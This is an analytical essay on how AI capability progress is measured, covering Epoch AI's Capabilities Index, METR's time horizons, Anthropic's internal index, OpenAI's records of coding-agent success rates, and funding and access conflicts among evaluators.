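Epoch AI prefers widely used benchmarks that test economically valuable skills and that AI models have not yet saturated. For the 2025 paper, it ran five of the benchmarks itself, three of which were mathematics tests, and took scores on the others from outside sources.

The outside results come from different scaffolds, and when an AI model has several scores on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues take the highest. This favours AI models that people test often. If repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of four will be about two points too high on average. Ho and colleagues leave out scaffolds built for a single benchmark, such as the many that developers made for SWE-bench Verified, because these would make an AI model look better than it generally is.

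A skill also counts more than once in an index if several benchmarks test it. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Barry's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), a note for Epoch AI, used separate indices for software engineering and math, and confirmed the strength in software. The gap in math may be closing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI.

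Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models' scores relative to their rivals'. It would also change the trend if the lead had passed from a company weaker at coding to a stronger one.

### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, going from 50% to 51% takes a gain of 0.02 units of ability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.35. The fit minimises errors in the scores, so it penalises a one-point error equally in both places. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore provides little information about how far an AI model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

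Mistakes in the benchmark make this worse. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, an AI model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and the benchmark cannot measure further gains in ability. At the low end of the scale, guessing gives 25% on questions with four options. Lewis notes that Epoch AI now adjusts the curve for guessing and for flawed questions.

New benchmarks are often so hard that few AI models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. That could inflate the estimated abilities of the first AI models to succeed on them, which would make the recent trend too steep.

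### Epoch AI's robustness tests

In the main fit, the abilities of leading AI models rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows the results when Ho and colleagues changed parts of the method.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dropping benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median trend of 0.54 units a year; 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
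| Requiring fewer benchmarks per AI model | Similar abilities, but more outliers |
| Fixing the scale with another benchmark | Small changes in abilities |
| Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Almost the same fit (R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864) |
| Using benchmarks that AI companies report, compared with ones they do not | Abilities 0.12 units higher, not statistically significant |

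Randomly dropping benchmarks changed the trend by up to about 20% in either direction. This is reassuring, but random removal mostly preserves the balance between subjects, so it doesn't test how the trend would differ if the index had contained few mathematics or coding tests from the start.

The last row shows a test for gaming. Ho and colleagues reasoned that if companies train for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results, AI models should look better on the benchmarks that companies report than on others. The difference of 0.12 units equals two to three months of progress at the average rate. The test compares only nine reported benchmarks with ten others, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Such an effect would distort the trend only if it grew over time.

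### When an edition changes

Epoch AI refits the ECI as it adds results, so an AI model's value can change long after its release. For example, o1's value was 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI has also reported two recent growth rates, about 15 points a year after April 2024 and 14 points a year since September 2024. Both differences are small. At 15 points a year, 0.4 of a point is about ten days of progress, and the two growth rates would lead to values only two points apart after two years.

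The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed much more between versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, although the model itself had not become worse. A newer model that scored 58 on version 4.3 would look three points weaker than Astra to someone who remembered the old score, when it was actually five points ahead on the same version.

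An index that simply averages scores falls when harder benchmarks replace easier ones. The ECI avoids this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty, but its values still depend on how well results from AI models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two.

### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and estimated from the data that the break came in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast.

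Ho and colleagues tried the same procedure on simulated histories in which growth never changed. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If an acceleration had a 50% prior probability and the procedure always detected real ones, a positive result would raise that probability to only 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. The real data also fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold.

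Epoch AI found stronger evidence of acceleration in a later study, which predicted the performance of newer AI models from that of older ones. The evidence was strong for three of four measures, all except WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI warns that progress outside programming and mathematics may not have sped up as much.

Whether forecasters include the break matters. Over two years, growth of 0.55 units a year adds 1.10 units and growth of 0.689 adds 1.38. Ho and colleagues convert ability into METR's measure with the formula

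time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so the extra 0.28 units would make the forecast horizon 2.8 times as long.

### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

By the same formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 every year. Starting from an AI model with a one-hour horizon, new models would reach 7.6 hours after one year and 58 hours after two. The second year's gain would equal the first year's on the index but be more than seven times as large in hours. Lewis argues that the ECI's nearly straight line and the steep curve of METR's horizons show essentially the same progress on different scales.

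The size of an acceleration depends on the scale, even among scales that rank AI models identically. Suppose an index stands at 100, rises by 10 points in each of the next two years and then by 19 in the third. Growth in the third year is 1.9 times as fast as in the first two years. If ability were proportional to the logarithm of the index, its growth would be 1.6 times as fast. If it were proportional to the square, its growth would be 2.2 times as fast.

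This question would be easy to settle if researchers had an independent unit of ability, as they do for running speed. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Nobody can establish that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145, because the intervals come from the scoring method. In the ECI, they come from the logistic curve, so in Lewis's example a move from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a move from 50% to 88% counts as two.

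Impressions of AI models do not settle the matter either. In an extended version of Ho and colleagues' fit, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that sparse early data made the estimate unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the index never measured how impressive an AI model seems.

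Units of time have the same problem. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes after the correction to its fit, and the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of progress, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress combined. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason to plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, though it does not prove that the logarithm is the correct unit.

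### Newer benchmarks and the apparent acceleration

Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would not change the broad pattern. He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the AI models they measure. Researchers design new tests to distinguish between the current leading models. If those tests respond to smaller differences in ability, scores rise faster even when ability grows steadily.

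The ECI's slopes (α) are supposed to correct for this. A steeper benchmark gets a higher α, so the same rise in score counts as a smaller gain in ability. But the correction works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the scores determine little more than the ranking of the AI models.

Lewis re-ran Epoch AI's public code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones, or about twice as high without regularisation. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models improved most. The 2024 acceleration could therefore come partly from testing more of what those models do well. Lewis finds some support for this in WeirdML, a benchmark with a low slope on which progress did not accelerate.

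This distortion is plausible, but Lewis does not show that it produced the acceleration. He acknowledges that the newer benchmarks might really have steeper curves, in which case the fit has corrected for them. Older benchmarks might also get low slopes because most AI models in the data score near the maximum on them. The distortion would account for the whole acceleration only if one unit gained after April 2024 represented about half as much progress as one gained before. More results from old AI models on new benchmarks, and from new models on old benchmarks, would help test this.

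Lewis offers a similar explanation for METR's horizons. METR's suite combines single-step tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and he suspects that the longer tasks separate AI models more sharply. Progress would then seem to speed up when AI models moved from the single-step tasks to the longer ones. This could help explain why growth differed before and after GPT-4. It explains less of the acceleration in 2024, because GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was already longer than any single-step task. Both the slow growth that followed and the 2024 acceleration were therefore measured largely on the longer tasks.

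### Predicting results that nobody has measured

An index can be useful without a natural unit. Epoch AI converts a model's ECI value back into a predicted score on each benchmark, and these predictions do not depend on how the scale is labeled. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z's expected score on Benchmark A is 88% whichever benchmark sets the zero point.

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They also used their index to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the conversion formula on about 60% of the AI models with both measures, and testing it on the rest gave an R² of 0.85. Predicting the horizons from scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher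 R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten AI models.

As in the shared-slope fit of METR's data, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by a fixed factor, here e^α. If the curve fits a given benchmark, an acceleration in the ECI therefore means that the odds of success on that benchmark are growing faster. Researchers can check this against benchmark results, but it does not establish that AI models are becoming more useful, or more broadly intelligent, at the same rate.

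A departure from an established straight line is informative for the same reason. If extending the old line predicts scores that are consistently too low, either the AI models or the benchmarks have changed. Someone could redraw the scale to make growth look steady again, but they would need a reason to shrink the units exactly where the prediction failed.

### Anthropic's version of the index

In its report of November 5, 2026, METR measured acceleration inside one company using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Eric Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varied more widely across the other methods METR examined.

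Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged overall that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, which limits what outsiders can check.

Several of the newest AI models in the assessment were unreleased. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. METR explained that its figure for acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

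Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public AI models could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. But he thinks the internal models rule this out.

A one-time jump in an index can easily look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with an additional jump of nine points halfway through the year starting in October 2025. A straight line fitted only to AI models from that year, released at even intervals, would rise by 28.5 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. The index would rise by only 15 points the next year. Distinguishing a jump from a faster rate requires AI models from after the jump, which makes Models 2, 3 and 4 unusually important.

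Plotting internal models at the end of their training would also distort the comparison, because such charts usually show public AI models at their release dates, some time after training ends. The internal models would appear too early. If the delay were three months, a gain of 28.5 points over 15 months would seem to have taken 12, and a true ratio of about 1.5 would appear as 1.9.

If analysts chose October 2025 as the dividing line after seeing the data, the ratio is probably too high, for the same reason as with METR's starting years.

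The ratio also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Ho and colleagues' rates for leading AI models illustrate how large this effect could be. A recent pace 1.9 times their rate of 0.689 units a year after April 2024 would be 2.4 times their average of 0.55 since 2023.

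The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR cautioned that the index may overstate the real improvement. "Two years of progress in one" means that the score rose in one year by as many points as it would have in two years at the earlier rate. This would amount to two years' worth of capability only if a point represented the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and only for the skills that Anthropic's benchmarks cover.

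## Records of real work inside AI companies

Test scores don't settle how well AI models do the work people actually give them. OpenAI has some direct evidence because its researchers hand over much of their daily work to coding agents, which are AI models with tools for writing and running code over many steps. In September and November 2026, the company published how often these agents succeed, sorted by how long each task would take a person. OpenAI's researchers choose new tasks every day, whereas METR gives every AI model the same ones.

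### How OpenAI counts successes

In September, OpenAI reported on tasks that people in its research organisation gave to coding agents from January to July. These people included managers and infrastructure staff as well as scientists. OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and dropped any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

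Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The trend would also shift if the uncertain share changed, for example because agents took on more work whose quality is hard to judge.

The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The September success rates also included tasks where a researcher had stepped in, which happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For tasks of that length, a 40% success rate by the September definition would therefore be less than 20% by the November one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) confirms that OpenAI updated its method for the new comparison, so the figures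 from the two reports don't form a single trend.

Counting a task as a success only if nobody intervened makes the records more like METR's tests, but it also makes success depend on how people behave. If a researcher interrupts an agent that would have finished alone, the task counts as a failure. Researchers supervising many agents have less time to interrupt. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at the busiest time of day, so some of the rise in unaided success could come from less supervision.

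### Results from March to October

On tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. From August to October, success varied widely by kind of work (see table). The table's figures for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

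| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves AI models to users | 25% |

In broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

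An agent that often fails alone can still be very useful to someone who corrects it. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal AI model to having a mid-career engineer and an AI model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rates measure how much agents can do unaided, as METR's horizons are meant to do.

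### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He starts with METR's 80% horizons, which reach four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. For newer AI models, he estimates the 80% horizon using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five-point increase on the ECI.

He then compares these estimates with the length of real tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts this at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the company's own figure to allow for some failures that may not be the agents' fault. He puts it at nine minutes for Google, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Unlike OpenAI's records, Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth. The estimates from the ECI are 33 times as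 long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

Multiplying back gives the horizons that Naam extrapolated, about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The rule of thumb behind them is reasonable because, at 14 ECI points a year, it implies that 80% horizons double every 4.3 months, close to AISI's estimate of 4.2 months from METR's data.

But 8.8 hours is an extrapolation beyond what METR's TH1.1 suite can measure. The shared slope implied by Barry's figures would put the 50% horizon at about 46 hours, and the suite's longest task takes 30 hours. Comparing OpenAI's 16 minutes with the four hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 15 instead of 33. The true ratio could still be higher, because OpenAI's researchers had newer AI models by October.

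The gap is also large without any adjustment or extrapolation to 80%. In October, agents at OpenAI succeeded on slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, which puts their 50% horizon at roughly two to two and a half hours. The longest 50% horizon that METR considers reliable on TH1.1 is 16 hours, about seven times as long.

### Whose time the estimates refer to

Naam acknowledges that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, who are new to the project, but argues that this cannot explain 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. It could explain most of each gap, though, leaving factors of only 3.3 and 4.1. In METR's 2025 results, each additional messy feature of a task had about the same effect as doubling the task's length, so two more such features than in METR's tasks would account for another factor of about four.

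This explanation works only if the companies estimated how long the tasks would take their own experts. OpenAI defines length as the estimated time "a human" would take, which could mean a researcher who knows the code or a skilled newcomer. If it means a newcomer, as in METR's suite, the tenfold correction does not apply and most of the gap needs another explanation. Timing both groups on a sample of the same tasks would show how to compare the two scales.

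Naam is therefore right that a horizon of several hours on METR's chart does not mean that a model can do several hours of an OpenAI researcher's work, but his ratios do not show that METR's measurements are wrong for the tasks METR tested.

A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, which matters more for forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Agents at OpenAI would need about a year and a half to make up the difference if horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, or about eight years if they double every 19 months.

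### How the 80% point is inferred

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He writes that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Knowing how much an 80% horizon depends on the fitting method would help test this claim.

OpenAI's four published success rates for March and October are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. If the geometric midpoints of the two task-length bands, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, represent the bands, a logistic curve through each month's two points gives a horizon at any success rate. The table compares a fit with a separate slope for each month to one that uses the average slope for both.

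| Fit and threshold | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate slopes, 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Shared slope, 50% | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Shared slope, 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

The same four percentages give doubling times from 3.5 to 19 months. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve for October is flatter. When each curve has its own slope, this flattening makes the 80% horizon grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

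Rounding alone makes the 80% horizons calculated with separate slopes very uncertain. If each published percentage could be off by up to half a point, the March value could be anywhere from about 9 to 17 minutes and the October value from about 12 to 21. These ranges overlap, so the four percentages are not enough to show that the 80% horizon grew. The October value of 16 minutes matches Naam's only by coincidence, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

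The shared-slope result agrees well with the ECI. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index, whose mix of benchmarks differs from Epoch AI's, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Over seven months, that is 9.6 points, or 1.9 doublings by Naam's rule of thumb, compared with 2.0 from the shared-slope fit. Naam's conclusion that real work is falling behind therefore depends heavily on choosing the 80% threshold and letting the slope change.

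A shared slope predicted new results best in Barry's tests on METR's data, but it may not fit OpenAI's records. The curve may have become flatter because agents now recover better from mistakes on long tasks, or because researchers choose long tasks more carefully. Measuring success rates on shorter tasks, where agents succeed about 80% of the time, would give a better estimate than extrapolating down from two hours.

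### What Naam's adjustments assume

Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the tools that agents use. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments has little effect on his overall conclusions. The 80% horizon, however, is quite sensitive to the adjustments.

If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds on 80% of the possible tasks succeeds on only 72% of all tasks. On the October curve with its own slope, success falls to 72% at almost twice the task length at which it is 80%, so removing the impossible tasks would nearly double the 80% horizon. It would lengthen the 50% horizon by only about a third. If the share of impossible tasks changed between June and October, applying the same correction to both months would distort the growth rate.

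Some correction for ambiguous tasks makes the comparison fairer, because METR removes or rewrites tasks found to have confusing instructions. But ambiguity is part of real work, and a good colleague would ask what an unclear request means. Removing all ambiguous tasks would make the records a worse measure of how much work agents can take over. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine may be partly due to the adjustment.

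Errors in the estimated task lengths could account for part of Naam's gap. If they are as large as those in METR's own estimates, they would put many tasks in the wrong length band and make the 80% horizon too short.

### Changes in what researchers hand over

No choice of curve can correct for changes in the tasks themselves. OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work shows how large the effect of such changes could be. In a hypothetical case, researchers delegate only two kinds of work: monitoring training runs, where the success rate stays at 79%, and writing code that serves AI models, where it stays at 25%. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That rise is almost as large as the entire increase recorded on two-to-four-hour tasks.

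The real mix of work did change. OpenAI's September report found that researchers used agents more for every kind of research activity between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates in the table. This shift would make progress look too fast. However, OpenAI measured the mix by how much text agents produced, which does not show how many two-to-four-hour tasks were of each kind.

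Researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks. As they trust agents more, they may hand over harder work within each band of task length, which would make progress look slower than it is. If the October tasks were as hard for agents as March tasks twice their length, then with the shared slope, agents would have succeeded on about 60% of the two-to-four-hour tasks from March instead of 46%. The true doubling time would then be 2.3 months instead of 3.5. If the October tasks were easier by the same amount, the doubling time would be 6.9 months.

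For this reason, OpenAI itself cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability, according to EconoTimes. The mix of AI models may also have changed. OpenAI lists a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason for its higher spending on agents. METR's horizon is measured for a single AI model, but a monthly success rate covers whatever models researchers used that month. A company's success rate could therefore jump when its staff switched to a model that had existed for some time.

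The records are good evidence of how capable AI agents were at a given time. In October, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, counting only tasks with a clear outcome. But the records cannot show how fast AI models improve on a fixed set of tasks. To measure that, OpenAI would have to save a sample of assignments, along with the code and data as they were at the time, and give the same assignments to later models.

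### What the companies publish

Naam's comparison covers only OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures the share of the company's work that Claude leads, while OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive. If staff gave Claude much more work and it failed more often, its share of the work could rise while its success rate fell.

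Even OpenAI's more detailed reports give summary figures without the underlying sessions, so outsiders cannot re-estimate the task lengths or check whether the classifier judged success correctly. OpenAI does publish low success rates as well as high ones, and it wants the law to require AI companies to report indicators of how much AI speeds up their research. For now, each company chooses which measure to publish, which months to cover and how to define success.

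## Interests of groups that design, measure and forecast

AI companies have a stake in how fast their models seem to improve. METR and Epoch AI don't sell AI models, but they have interests too. Their funders may prefer certain results, and both groups may avoid offending AI companies if they depend on them for access to models and data. Researchers who already believe that AI is dangerous or advancing quickly may question a result that shows slow progress more than one that shows fast progress. People known for a metric or a forecast have a reason to defend it. These interests can favor different results.

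### Who pays METR and Epoch AI

Nearly all of METR's income comes from donations. The donors it lists include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

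METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She offered this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

AI companies let METR use their models for free, in some cases for general research. METR calls this free use "significant" but does not say how much it is worth. If a company withdrew it, METR could still pay to test that company's public models, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased ones.

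Epoch AI gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totalling $47.8 million, or about 96% of listed donations with a stated amount. A single grant of $22.7 million, from October 2026, makes up nearly half of that total.

Open Philanthropy categorized its early grants to Epoch AI under potential risks from advanced AI. A funder with that concern might welcome evidence of rapid progress, but it also needs accurate forecasts, because a forecast that is years too early would lead it to spend money at the wrong time.

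Unlike METR, Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies. Its clients and partners include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. It does not publish how much it is paid, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its income comes from AI companies.

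Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. It discloses these investments. They give it only a weak incentive to exaggerate progress, because one reading of the ECI can hardly move share prices.

The two groups are also connected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences have supported both, and Epoch AI worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Jean-Stanislas Denain, second author of the paper behind the ECI, now works at METR, and Barry has written notes for both organisations. AISI, whose hacking tasks gave the closest match to METR's trend, has donated to METR. Agreement among these groups is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be, although AISI wrote and timed its own tasks.

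### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark on which its own model then set a record. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and contributed technical expertise. OpenAI owns the problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

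Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. Its contract with OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI requested permission before the announcement, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before presenting its o3 model in December. The public learned of the funding at the same time as o3's record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not disclose until January 2025, after complaints, that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

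A contractor who had worked on the project complained in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most people, including most contractors, had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them, even though the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors this. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have communicated more systematically.

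OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not verify either statement.

To allow an independent check, Epoch AI set aside 50 of the 300 problems and gave OpenAI their questions but not their solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising this set in January 2025, so it could not have used the set to check o3's record from the previous December. The set also provides limited protection, because a company that knows the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train its models on similar problems.

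Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose an AI model can honestly solve 25% of the problems. By chance alone, the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250))

which is about 6.7 percentage points. Access to the solutions would have to raise the score by some 13 points before the difference was clearly more than chance.

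In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It also audited the FrontierMath data for OpenAI that year. Errors on this scale may have distorted the scores more than the sponsorship did. Wrong answer keys lower the best AI models' scores the most, so progress looks slower than it is. The correction came 19 months after FrontierMath was announced, and OpenAI's ownership may have contributed to the delay by limiting who could look at the problems.

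### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it data on training and computing power, as well as the benchmark scores of unreleased AI models. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

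METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, according to a German translation of METR's summary that uncutnews.ch reposted as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster.

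The redactions hardly affect METR's main estimate, that the pace roughly doubled, because readers would reach nearly the same number from the AECI result, which METR could publish. However, the AECI also relies on scores that Anthropic supplied. The cause of the acceleration is harder to check because Anthropic wanted to keep information about it secret. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

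It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome rapid progress. Its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call. But the same evidence could lead to stricter regulation.

METR has criticised Anthropic publicly despite depending on it for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development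 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic gave METR the 11 weeks of access after the first criticism, so METR evidently did not have to praise the company to keep working with it.

But companies still choose who reviews them and negotiate the terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5, 2026. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

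Later that month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems under a separate arrangement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions to its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Those redactions covered details such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. As METR sees more sensitive evidence, companies have more reason to redact it.

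Confidentiality can also keep METR's staff from correcting a misleading public number, even when they know why it is wrong. METR (2026) describes a policy against staff commenting on AI companies based on non-public information. Without such a rule, companies would share little of their data.

### Forecasting what colleagues measure

METR's stated mission is to give the world early warning of catastrophic risks from AI, including loss of control over it. Epoch AI calls itself neutral on whether advancing AI is good and says its staff disagree on the question. If prior beliefs affect the numbers, METR's staff are more likely than Epoch AI's to lean toward results that look alarming.

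Their recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious, though. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's estimate of about two times was higher than its own researchers had expected. This is some evidence that their wishes did not shape the estimate, but a result can surprise a team and still fit its broader concern about AI.

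Ajeya Cotra's roles overlap more directly, because she works at METR and forecasts the horizons that METR measures. In January, she forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She also doubted that METR could build tasks that could measure such long horizons by the end of the year.

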